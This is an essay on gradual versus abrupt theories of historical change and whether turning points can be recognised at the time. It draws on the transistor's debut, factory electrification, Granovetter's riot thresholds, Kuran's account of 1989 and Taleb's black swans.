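# Smooth and bumpy theories of history, and whether turning points can be recognised as they happen

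## Gradual change, abrupt change and the question of recognition

Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about how societies change. Some think change comes mainly through many small steps over a long time, while others think most of it happens in a few short periods. The disagreement bears on the practical question of whether people can recognise a turning point while they are living through it.

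Two events show why it is hard to say whether people can recognise turning points as they happen. In the summer of 1948 Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, called reporters to New York to show them the transistor, a tiny device that amplifies electrical signals and could replace the vacuum tube. The New York Times gave it a few paragraphs on page 46, in a column called "The News of Radio", as the Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* recounts. The column led with a radio show, *Our Miss Brooks*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Transistor, They Sparked a Revolution* (1999). In 1969 Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a study of American diplomatic archives, lists the landing among the events that people hailed as historic at once and still regard that way. But the landing itself depended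 on transistors, as does nearly every machine that now computes or communicates.

A *smooth theory* of history is the view that large historical change is the sum of many small steps, with no short period accounting for most of it. A *bumpy theory* is the view that a few short periods or events account for most large historical change. These are convenient labels for a debate that scholars conduct under many names, including gradualism, continuity, discontinuity and critical junctures. A *watershed* is an event or short period after which a society's course differs lastingly from what it would otherwise have been. The moon landing is a doubtful case by this definition. Few people would deny that it was historic, but it is hard to say what it lastingly changed.

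The number of turning points to recognise depends on which theory is right. If a bumpy theory is right, turning points account for most historical change, so missing one is a serious mistake. If a strict smooth theory is right, there are hardly any, and nearly everyone who claims to be living through one is wrong.

Hewson (2019), a critic of the bumpy outlook, gives one of its fullest descriptions in *Discontinuism and Its Discontents*. What he calls strong discontinuism holds that the important features of the modern world are recent, have shallow roots, appeared suddenly, came about through very large changes, belong to an epoch sharply cut off from earlier ones, and will probably not last. He finds most of this in Marx, Foucault, the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein and the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who held that British legislation created market society almost from nothing in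 the nineteenth century. Hewson thinks the strong version is untenable and prefers a moderate one, in which large changes occur but build on old foundations, and some parts of the modern world arrived gradually.

### Speed, size and visibility

Hewson is right to list suddenness and magnitude as separate theses, though the word "revolution" tends to merge them. Industrialisation was an enormous change, but it took decades or even centuries, so the historian Penelope Corfield, in *Reconsidering Revolutions* (2011), would rather not call it a revolution at all. Political revolutions can be very fast and still have little lasting effect, because they can fail, halt, recede or provoke a counter-revolution that restores much of the old order.

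How fast a change happens also depends on what one is timing. The transistor was first demonstrated on 23 December 1947, but its effect on how people worked and communicated built up over decades. Anyone who calls the transistor an abrupt change has to say whether they mean the invention or its consequences.

How visible a change was is a further question, and some definitions of an event require that people noticed it at the time. Wevers (2021), in *Event Flow*, a study of how events shaped the news between 1950 and 1995, quotes a definition of an event as a remarkable occurrence, "one that is widely noted and commented on by contemporaries". By that definition, no event could go unnoticed, and the transistor's debut barely qualifies as one. Wevers's approach does make attention measurable, because front pages can carry less new information than usual when a big story breaks, and a computer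 can detect the drop. But this measures what editors and readers noticed, not whether it would matter in fifty years.

### Foresight, recognition and later judgement

*Foresight* is judging correctly, before an event, that it will happen. *Recognition* is judging correctly and with good reason, during an event or soon after, that it is a watershed. Either can occur without the other. NASA planned the moon landing for years, so anyone who read a newspaper could foresee it, but foreseeing it did not show whether it would have lasting importance. The fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 surprised most observers, yet they hailed it as historic within hours.

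The words "with good reason" exclude lucky guesses. A columnist who greeted every new gadget as the start of a new age would have been right about the transistor in 1948, but would not have recognised the change. The technical staff at Bell Laboratories are a better example of recognition. The Linda Hall Library reports that they were convinced of the device's importance while the popular press was not, and they knew the limits of vacuum tubes. Any question about whether people recognised a change should therefore specify which people.

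Any test of whether people recognise turning points as they happen has to check their views against later judgement, meaning what historians conclude once the consequences are known. That judgement is imperfect. *Explaining large historical change* (2020) argues that a historical period is not an objective thing but an assemblage of currents, actors and institutions about which historians can tell several honest stories, as Tocqueville and Simon Schama did about the French Revolution. There can still be a turning point to recognise, because whether a society's course would have been different without some event does not depend on how anyone later divides the past into periods. But nobody can observe the course that history did not take, so historians have to estimate it, and they will sometimes disagree.

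Recognition can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a turning point that people did not recognise at the time, and a *false alarm* is an event that people called a turning point at the time but that later proved not to be one. Popular collections of famous misses are weaker evidence than they look. One favourite example is the reception of the papers by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace on natural selection, which the Linnean Society of London heard on 1 July 1858. The following May the society's president, Thomas Bell, remarked that the past year had brought no discovery of the kind that revolutionises a science. The Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018) takes this to show that Bell had no inkling of what had begun. The Wallace Fund (2017) argues that the papers did attract interest, and that Bell, an opponent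 of evolution, probably meant the remark as a slight. If so, he had noticed the papers and wanted to belittle them. The botanist Joseph Hooker, who was at the meeting, remembered that the audience was silent and thought they found the subject too novel and too ominous to discuss.

Even well-attested misses would not show how good people are at recognising turning points, because they leave out the false alarms. Someone with no skill could avoid every miss by declaring all events historic, or avoid every false alarm by declaring none historic. Measuring skill therefore requires counting both kinds of error.

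Risi and colleagues studied 1,952,029 cables from the US State Department between 1973 and 1979, most of them about routine business. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these, or 0.09 per cent, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers used each cable's markings, such as its secrecy and the seniority of the officials who had to read it, to score how important it had seemed to the diplomats who wrote it. They then checked whether the historians had chosen the high-scoring cables. For 1979, using the cut-off that best balanced missed cables against false alarms, they identified 17 of the 168 chosen cables and wrongly flagged 753 others.

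How well the diplomats did depends heavily on the measure used. A cable that the scores flagged had about a 2 per cent chance of entering the official record. That is roughly forty times the *base rate*, the share of all cables that entered the record, so the diplomats' impressions did contain information. Yet about 98 per cent of the flags were wrong, and a clerk who flagged nothing would have classified 99.95 per cent of the cables correctly, against 99.72 per cent for the scores. Overall accuracy is close to worthless as a measure when the target is very rare. True watersheds are presumably much rarer than cables worth printing, which makes the problem worse.

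We should also expect false alarms, because recent events seem more important simply for being recent. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a list of historical milestones that someone said should include Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet", and questions whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. If people forget more of the distant past, milestones will seem to cluster near the present whether or not change is speeding up. The paper says that a short list of only the most important milestones would largely avoid this distortion. That seems reasonable, but it requires knowing which recent events belong on the list.

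Distance can also make past change look smoother than it was. *Fritz Haber* (2011), an essay on the German chemist, says that people look indulgently on the "lazy flow" of earlier centuries, which seem smooth only because they are remote. Haber lived from 1868 to 1934, and the essay argues that his world changed at least as much in those 66 years as the world has since 1945. The present may therefore seem bumpier than the past only because it is closer.

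### The simple prediction

People might expect breaks to be visible and gradual change not to be, because one person can compare conditions before and after a break, while a slow change makes nothing look different on any particular day. If this were right, every case would fall into the top left or the bottom right of this table.

| | Seen at the time | Unseen at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | The fall of the Berlin Wall, 1989 | The transistor's public debut, 1948 |
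| **Gradual** | The growth of industrial cities in the nineteenth century | The spread of literacy since about 1700 |

Literacy is Corfield's example of a long trend that was "relatively imperceptible at the time", and it fits the guess well. She also mentions the growth of towns and cities, which fits it less well. Urbanisation may well have escaped notice as a worldwide trend over three centuries, but people in Victorian Britain did notice it. A census counted the towns every ten years from 1801, and in 1843 the clergyman Robert Vaughan published *The Age of Great Cities*, a book about his own time.

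Abrupt changes are therefore not always easier to recognise than gradual ones. People notice a slow change once somebody counts it, or once it has moved far enough within a single lifetime. A sudden change can go almost unnoticed when its importance lies in consequences that have yet to occur. Reporters who saw the transistor demonstrated at Bell Laboratories in 1948, for example, had only a radio and some headphones by which to judge it.

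### From geology to history

The debate over gradual and abrupt change took its modern form in geology. Georges Cuvier, the French naturalist who established that species go extinct, attributed the sharp breaks between layers of fossils to "revolutions" in the earth's history, and thought present-day processes were too weak to have caused them. Charles Lyell took the opposite view in his *Principles of Geology* (1830–33). O'Hara's *A Brief History of Geology* reprints an 1829 letter in which Lyell stated the book's principle that the only causes that have ever acted are those acting now, and that they "never acted with different degrees of energy from that which they now ...". Lyell thought that ordinary rivers, volcanoes and earthquakes could explain the geological record, given enough time.

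The Cambridge scholar William Whewell named the two camps in an 1832 review, part of which Today in Science History reproduces. He expected geologists to divide into "Uniformitarians", who held that geological change had been uniform in intensity over the long run, and "Catastrophists", who held that violent episodes had interrupted long periods of calm. Whewell did not side with Lyell. In his *History of the Inductive Sciences*, he treated Time and Force as rival explanations, and objected to explaining a tilted mountain range by ten thousand small earthquakes if the rocks indicated that it had tilted all at once.

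Lyell's opponents accepted more of his position than the names suggest. Dresow (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, shows that they agreed that the laws of nature are constant and that geologists should reason from present causes to past ones. But they denied that this meant those causes had always worked at the same strength. They were right, and the same reasoning applies to human affairs. A historian can believe that ordinary motives and institutions explain everything and still believe in sudden breaks. The biologist T. H. Huxley illustrated the point in 1869 with a clock. Its pendulum swings evenly, but the same mechanism makes the hammer strike, and the hammer could be rigged to set off a barrel of gunpowder. He imagined that two schools of clock theorists might then arise, "one studying the hammer and the other the pendulum".

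By the time Lyell died in 1875, leading geologists were drawing on both gradualist and catastrophist ideas. According to the University of Oregon's *Catastrophism*, catastrophic explanations came back into favour after 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues traced a layer rich in the metal iridium, laid down around the time the dinosaurs died out, to an asteroid impact.

Geologists could ignore the question of recognition because no one had been present to notice the changes they studied, but people who carried the argument into politics had to face it. In the 1880s Lev Tikhomirov, a Russian revolutionary who had turned against revolution, wrote that his former comrades' faith in a coming upheaval merely reflected Cuvier's discredited geology. The Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied in *A New Champion of Autocracy* (1889) that earthquakes still happen, whatever had become of Cuvier. He argued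 that history does make leaps, but only after slow development has prepared them. He also argued that suddenness is relative to the observer. An eclipse is sudden to the ignorant but not to the astronomer, and a revolution need not surprise someone who understands the society around them. His own record counts against that last claim, since in the same essay he confidently announced that a workers' revolution was coming in the advanced countries of the West, and the great revolution of the next generation came in Russia.

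Historians now usually discuss this in terms of continuity and change. They ask, for example, whether the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 remade European politics, or whether Roosevelt's New Deal broke with earlier American policy or extended it. Many distrust talk of sudden breaks. *Against revolutions*, an article on how people tell the history of science, argues that talk of revolutions gives too much prominence to crisis and to heroic challenges to authority. It also argues that such stories still shape teaching and research even after scholars have explicitly rejected them.

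Economists divide along similar lines. Douglass North held that institutions change incrementally and left little room for discontinuity. Joseph Schumpeter thought the history of capitalism "more like a series of explosions than a gentle though incessant transformation". But in a passage that Project Syndicate's *The macroscope in institutional history* quotes at length, he conceded that every change in social life, when examined in detail, seems to consist of many small influences, in steps so small that exact dates lose almost all meaning. The step that finally brings success, he wrote, is usually only the last of many and often minor in itself.

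## How gradual change adds up to a new era

Schumpeter conceded that historical change breaks down into tiny steps when examined closely. These steps can still produce a different world, partly because growth compounds. Something that grows by a fraction *g* each year multiplies by (1 + *g*)ⁿ over *n* years, because each year's growth builds on all the growth before it.

In American factories, for example, output per hour of work was 2.8 times as high in 1953 as in 1919, a rise of 3.1 per cent a year, according to figures in energy researcher Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). At that rate, a worker who made 100 shirts a week in 1919 would make 103 in 1920 and about 280 in 1953. At 1.3 per cent, the rate of the thirty years before 1919, the worker would make 101 in 1920 and about 155 in 1953. Nobody on the shop floor would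 notice the difference between 101 shirts and 103, but over a working life the faster growth leads to a different standard of living.

Devine's figures imply that output per hour rose by 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s but by only 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937. If it had grown at a steady 3.1 per cent, no single year would have contributed more than about a twentieth of the total rise. An average growth rate makes any period look smooth, so this calculation shows only that small yearly gains could have produced the total rise.

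Growth can keep compounding only if people keep finding improvements, and some inventions make further improvements easier to find. Economists call the most important of these *general-purpose technologies*. They include steam and electricity, are used across most of the economy, and improve for decades. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) quote an explanation that an electric motor or a computer chip makes research in other industries more productive, rather than providing a finished solution, and that the resulting inventions increase its value. David and Wright also worry that economists have applied the label too freely, to everything from waterwheels to lasers, and suggest that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

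### Braudel's three timescales

The French historian Fernand Braudel (1902–85) built a method of writing history around slow change. In a 1958 essay, *History and the Social Sciences*, he distinguished three timescales. Structures, the slowest, last for centuries. His example is the European economy between the fourteenth century and about 1750, when goods moved mainly by water, harvests often failed, and disease and hunger could undo generations of population growth. Cycles last between ten and fifty years, such as the rise in European prices from 1791 to 1817 and their fall from 1817 to 1852. Events are the quickest. In *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949), Braudel left them until last, and he gave the heading "A victory that led nowhere?" to his section on the aftermath of Lepanto, the great naval battle of 1571.

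Braudel ranked events lowest partly because he thought structures limited what any event could change. Winning a battle did not make ships faster or mountain soil richer. He also thought events misled the people who lived through them, writing that an event's "delusive smoke" fills their minds but does not last.

Braudel also had personal reasons for playing down events. *Out of Italy*, a London Review of Books essay on one of his later books, recounts that he drafted much of *The Mediterranean* from memory in German prison camps, and that he later said he had needed to reject the news that reached him there. "Down with occurrences, especially vexing ones!" he wrote. That is an understandable way to survive a prison camp, but it isn't evidence that the events were unimportant, and the war he was trying to look beyond changed Europe permanently.

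Braudel is only partly a smooth theorist. His structures mostly explain why things stay the same, and he said much less about how people's actions create new structures. He accepted that the upheavals of the eighteenth century ended the economic system he had described, and he thought it a mistake to study only one timescale. He also claimed that people notice short bursts of change as soon as they begin, but notice long movements only much later. He thought that he himself would have smiled in disbelief if someone had told him in 1935, when he was teaching in Brazil, that Europe was in decline.

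In *Turning Points*, the historian Niall Ferguson similarly compares history to an oil tanker that turns slowly while its crew's emotions change suddenly. He warns against exaggerating the importance of even 1989, and notes that people who invested in emerging markets that year did much better than people who invested in the West. Stock returns are an odd measure of historical importance, but he is right that the growth of China's economy had no single night comparable to the fall of the Berlin Wall.

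### The electrification of factories

The electrification of American factories is probably the best-documented case of slow change with large effects. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made it famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A dynamo is a machine that turns motion into electricity. David was writing for economists who could not understand why productivity grew so slowly while computers were spreading everywhere, and he pointed out that electricity had once presented the same puzzle.

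Thomas Edison lit his first successful filament lamp in 1879. David dates the first generating stations in New York and London to 1881, though according to Invention & Technology, Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began commercial operation on 4 September 1882. Factories started using electric motors at about the same time. Yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The table shows Devine's figures for the electric share of factory drive beside a simple mathematical curve.

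| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1899 | 5% | 6% |
| 1909 | 25% | 20% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% | 80% |
| 1939 | 86% | 94% |

Electricity took so long to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories to get much out of it. *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a later article by Devine, describes the stages. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to rows of machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole plant. At first, owners who bought electric motors put them where the engine had been and kept the shafts. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor driving 1,200 looms. Other owners gave each group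 of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they began to put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called *unit drive*.

Unit drive removed the shafts, so engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work and install cranes wherever they wanted them. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories. The new layout mattered far more than the savings on energy, since fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

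Most owners still waited. David and Wright explain that scrapping a working steam-era factory did not pay, and that electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also attributes delays to shortcomings in electricity transmission and financial markets. It finds that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity relative to those who did not, which supports David's account with evidence from individual businesses.

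Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally picked up in the 1920s, nearly forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened. For about three decades, output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

### Why no single year stands out

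New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path called a *logistic curve*. If *s* is the share of users who have switched, the share grows each year by about *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *r* is a constant that sets the pace. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to switch. The curve in the table has its midpoint in 1919 and an *r* of 0.14. It stays within about five percentage points of the real share until 1929, then overshoots.

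On this curve, the electric share rises by 3.49 percentage points in its steepest year and 3.46 in the next. No factory owner or census could have detected the difference. The real path was rougher, but horsepower figures compiled by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, suggest that the share never rose by much more than 3 points a year on average between counts. The counts were several years apart, so an unusual year might not show up in these averages.

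The curve also has no beginning, because it never quite reaches zero. It passes 1 per cent in 1886, 10 per cent in 1903 and 50 per cent in 1919, and a historian could defend any of these years as the start of the electric age.

All this is much easier to see afterwards. In 1899, when the share was 5 per cent, nobody could know whether it would reach 80 per cent or stall at 10, because the early curve looks much the same either way. David and Wright warn that the dynamo's curve cannot be used to predict how computers will spread, because that will depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

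### What a smooth theory predicts about recognition

If change is smooth, people should notice little difference from one year to the next but a great deal over decades. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, illustrates this with the invented life of Thomas Avery, who is born in rural Georgia in 1865. His father ploughs with mules and his mother cooks over an open fire. By the time Avery dies in 1945, he has long been used to electric light, indoor plumbing and cars. He could have known that he had lived through an enormous change without being able to say when it happened.

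Scholars do not always take the long view. Pierson (2014) opens *Big, Slow-Moving, and … Invisible* by complaining that political science inherited from journalism "an excessive tendency to concentrate on the here and now".

A smooth theory also predicts that specialists in the first sector a change reaches will be the first to notice it. Printers and textile manufacturers were among the earliest to use motors, because they needed cleanliness and steady speed. Engineers could see the results in particular factories long before national figures showed them. If factories producing a twentieth of the country's output became 25 per cent more productive, the national figure would rise by little more than 1 per cent, and a bad harvest or a recession could easily hide that.

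The engineers' predictions were good but not perfect. In the 1890s most of them advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. By 1904, well before the productivity surge, most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, according to Devine. The engineers' record may look better than it was, because it is easy to pick out the farsighted ones once we know what happened. Other people noticed electric motors but misjudged what they would do. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, writes that people first valued electric drive as a way to revive small workshops and break up centralised industry. Electricity later transformed the large factory instead.

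If change is smooth, any date for the start of a new era is partly a convention, though nobody could sensibly date the electrification of American factories to 1850 or 1950. A person in 1900 who failed to announce the electric age had not missed a turning point in the way someone might miss an important battle. At most, that person could have recognised that a trend had begun and might go a long way.

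### When small steps cross a threshold

The most serious objection to smooth theories is that small steps can add up to a sudden change. A river can rise an inch a day for weeks without harming the town beside it, then flood the town in an hour once it tops the levee. Electrification was somewhat like this. The price of power fell gradually, but a factory owner either built a new factory or kept the old one. David and Wright themselves call the productivity surge of the 1920s a "remarkable discontinuity".

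A gradualist can reply with Schumpeter's point that the final step, like the last inch of water, is only one of many. People and businesses also usually reach their thresholds at different times. A printer might find it worth switching to electricity in 1889, while a mill owner with a sound steam engine might wait until it wore out in 1925. Although each switch is abrupt, the total number who have switched still follows a smooth curve.

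I think this second reply works for the spread of motors, which shows no jump, but less well for productivity growth, which sped up in nearly every industry in the same decade. David and Wright attribute the surge partly to the labour market. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, new laws then kept it low, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Britain electrified its factories faster than America did after the war, yet productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent a year. Decades of slow diffusion made the American surge possible, but the war and the immigration laws, the kind of events that Braudel ranked lowest, seem to have affected its size and timing.

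The reply also fails when thresholds lie close together, or when each person who crosses causes the next to cross, because the total then jumps as well. A gradualist can still trace the jump to a long accumulation of small causes, but anyone who had judged the future by the size of the latest step would have been surprised.

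## How abrupt change happens, and why it can surprise those who live through it

When each person who joins in prompts another to join, a tiny difference at the start can decide whether anything happens at all. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with 100 people milling around a square. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. A hothead with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person may have a threshold of 80, since the police are less likely to catch any one rioter when there are many.

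Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. Now change the threshold of 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but no one joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the rioting crowd as radicals and the quiet one as solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

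If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower, then the example follows the rule *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. As he spread the thresholds further apart, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The average threshold was still 25, so an observer who had correctly measured only the average would have had no warning.

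Chance makes riots even harder to predict. If a city's people have evenly spread thresholds for joining a riot and crowds of 100 gather at random, 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start one. Another 14 per cent will contain one person who starts and nobody who follows. So about half the crowds stay quiet while others riot, even though the city's grievances are the same.

Later work suggests that crowds depend less on these accidents than the original model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people occasionally act against their own thresholds. When thresholds were rigid, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds at Granovetter's critical point. With a little randomness, this happened in practically all of the crowds within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold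 was reached and filled the gap that had stopped the riot from spreading. Where people with low thresholds were scarcer, the same randomness sometimes started a riot that would otherwise not have begun. Macy and Evtushenko think such "spontaneous instigation" may help explain the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011.

An outbreak in a large, discontented population may therefore be quite predictable in principle, if not to the day. But predicting it requires knowing people's thresholds, which those living under a dictatorship have good reason to hide.

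### Why 1989 was a surprise

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) bases a theory of revolution on *preference falsification*, in which people who dislike their government pretend to support it as long as the opposition looks weak. Each person sees only the others' pretended loyalty and concludes that resistance is hopeless. Then a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few people who need little encouragement speak out, which makes it safer for others to do so, and a government that looked unshakeable can lose its support very quickly.

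Kuran published the theory in 1989, the year the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and applied it to them in 1991. He argued that East Europeans had hidden their opinions so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The secret police could find out that an engineer told jokes about the party, but not easily what the engineer would do if 50,000 people were already in the street, and the engineer may not have known either. In Leipzig, East Germany, the Monday demonstrations grew through the autumn of 1989, and each march that ended without a massacre made the next one look safer.

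The same process explains why the revolutions soon seemed inevitable. Once it was safe to complain, people voiced grievances they had hidden for decades, which gave anyone looking back plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody had beforehand. Some of that evidence was unreliable. Late joiners presented themselves as long-standing opponents, according to *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a blog's summary of Kuran's argument. Such evidence encourages *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was.

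In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran lists other revolutions that he says nobody foresaw, including the French Revolution and the Iranian Revolution of 1979. He points out that weeks before the Russian monarchy fell in February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. *Explaining the Unexpected* (Walters and Howard, 2014) compares scholarship on Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab world in 2011. Walters and Howard think it unreasonable to expect political scientists to predict such upheavals, but they criticise the profession for having been poorly prepared even to explain them.

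The Soviet collapse was not completely unforeseen. The sociologist Randall Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, recalls arguing in 1980 that the Soviet empire would collapse within the next 30 to 50 years; it collapsed after eleven. He had reasoned from the costs of holding a large empire together, which were far easier to observe than private opinions. His forecast was a success, but it would have been little help to someone deciding in September 1989 whether to join a march.

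Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because the hidden opinions that would show a country is ready for revolution come to light mainly when a revolution happens. A dictatorship that survives might have many secret opponents but nothing has set off a revolt, or it might be popular.

### Why some breaks last

A revolt can collapse in a week, so a theory of turning points has to explain why some changes last. Social scientists use *critical juncture* to mean a short period of large change that sets a society's course for a long time. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan introduced the idea in 1967. They traced the divisions of European politics to upheavals such as the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution, which set church against state and workers against employers. They argued that the resulting political alignments stayed "frozen" for generations.

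But Lipset and Rokkan did not explain what kept the alignments frozen. In 1968 Arthur Stinchcombe suggested one answer, that an arrangement can produce the conditions for its own survival, even after its original cause has gone. The standard typewriter keyboard is an example of what economists call *lock-in*. Typists learn the layout that offices use, and offices buy the layout that typists know, so it stays in use even if the original reason for choosing it no longer applies.

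A simple game shows how lock-in can make an early accident matter. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn becomes two-thirds red, and red is twice as likely as white to come up next. Over many draws the share of red balls settles down, but it can settle almost anywhere between zero and 100 per cent. The first draw moves the share by about 17 percentage points, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a point. An observer who knew the rules could tell that the early draws were important, but seeing a ball drawn from the urn would not be enough.

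Scholars of critical junctures disagree about how much freedom people have during one. Some think old constraints weaken and leaders can choose among very different futures, while others think earlier conditions largely determine the choice. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen objects to the emphasis on junctures, because institutions can also change a great deal through small, cumulative adjustments. A law may stay in force for a century while officials gradually come to use it for a new purpose.

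Critical junctures are hard to recognise as they happen because a lasting legacy is part of their definition. Scholars debated during the COVID-19 pandemic whether it would be one. They all knew something enormous was happening, but whether it was a juncture depended on what governments and voters would still be doing decades later. The philosopher Arthur Danto raised the same difficulty about historical significance in general.

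### Long calm and short bursts

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that evolution, too, alternates between stability and rapid change, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. They argued that most species change little for millions of years, and that new ones usually arise when a small population becomes isolated and evolves quickly, so few fossils preserve the transition. Biologists had generally expected fossils to show one species turning gradually into another, and blamed the missing intermediate forms on gaps in the rock, but Eldredge and Gould thought the fossil record was more reliable than that.

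"Quickly" here means over roughly tens of thousands of years. That is an instant on a geological timescale, but no animal alive at the time would have noticed the change. A change can therefore seem abrupt to a historian even if the people living through it could not perceive it.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones brought the idea into the study of government in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They attribute abrupt policy change to shifts in attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave most policies to specialists who broadly agree with one another. These specialists make small adjustments and fend off critics, so policy changes little. But if critics persuade people to see the issue differently, other politicians, courts and journalists take an interest. Their interest attracts more interest,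 and a policy can change more in a few years than in the previous thirty.

Civilian nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s a small circle of officials, companies and members of Congress promoted it as a source of progress, with little opposition. Opponents later drew attention to its dangers and took their case to regulators, courts and other congressional committees, and orders for new American reactors collapsed in the second half of the 1970s. Government budgets show a similar pattern. Most change only slightly from year to year, but drastic changes are far more common than they would be if budget changes followed a bell curve.

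The budget figures are good evidence that policy moves in bursts, but they do not show that attention causes the bursts, because wars and recessions also change budgets suddenly. Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the pattern from biology, but the fossil record is not evidence about Congress, so they had to supply their own explanation. If their explanation is right, people will usually notice a burst of policy change, because a surge of attention produces it. People may also be too confident during the calm, taking thirty quiet years as proof that a policy is secure.

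### Taleb's jumps and a historian's reply

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb goes further than any of these scholars, arguing that history jumps and that the people living through it cannot see where it is going. He calls an event a *black swan* if it lies far outside the normal range, has an extreme effect, and seems explainable afterwards. He contrasts areas where no single case matters much, such as people's heights, with areas where one case can dominate the total, such as book sales, and puts much of politics and economics in the second group. There, averages and past experience are poor guides because the next case may outweigh all the earlier ones.

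Taleb draws part of his argument from his own life. He grew up in Lebanon, where adults assured him that the civil war that began in 1975 would be over in days. It lasted until 1990. During the war he read *Berlin Diary*, which the American correspondent William Shirer kept in Nazi Germany and published in 1941. Taleb was impressed that Shirer had apparently written each entry without knowing what would happen next, so the diary does not present events as leading to the Second World War, as a later history would. He was also struck that the French, as Shirer recorded, believed Hitler was a passing phenomenon, and that no one imagined how much destruction was coming.

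A diary is a better guide than memory to what people knew at the time, but it is still one reporter's view, and Shirer had the chance to revise his entries after France fell. The book also contains a great deal of alarm about Germany. Shirer and many of the people he met saw a danger but didn't realise how large it was.

Bennett (2014), in *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, defends historians against Taleb but agrees with him about forecasting. Few scholars are as sceptical of long-range prediction as historians. Taleb also concludes that historians' explanations are mostly good-sounding stories, which Bennett thinks does not follow. In October 1999 a pilot, Captain Chris Phatswe, destroyed the Air Botswana fleet. The airline could hardly have predicted this, but anyone can now explain it by his decision and by what was presumably poor security. Historians can use information that did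 not exist, or that nobody had put together, until the event took place. They can also identify causes that made an event more likely without making it certain.

Taleb replies that historians could have explained the opposite outcome just as well. If Hannibal had beaten Rome, they would have found convincing reasons for that too. Bennett accepts that several stories can fit the same facts, but points out that geologists have the same trouble with the earth's past. Both can look for new evidence and argue until some explanations fail. That seems right, but Bennett himself admits that for a close contest, such as the war on the Eastern Front in 1941, the evidence might have supported either ending.

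Bennett says that how much of history comes in unexpected jumps is an empirical question. He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a good candidate for a black swan, and perhaps the First World War, but not the Second. A nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 would have been catastrophic but not a black swan, because everybody knew it could happen. The growth of Europe's population in the eighteenth century and the building of city sewers in the nineteenth do not fit the model at all. The atomic bomb shocked the world in 1945, but a large and highly organised project had produced it.

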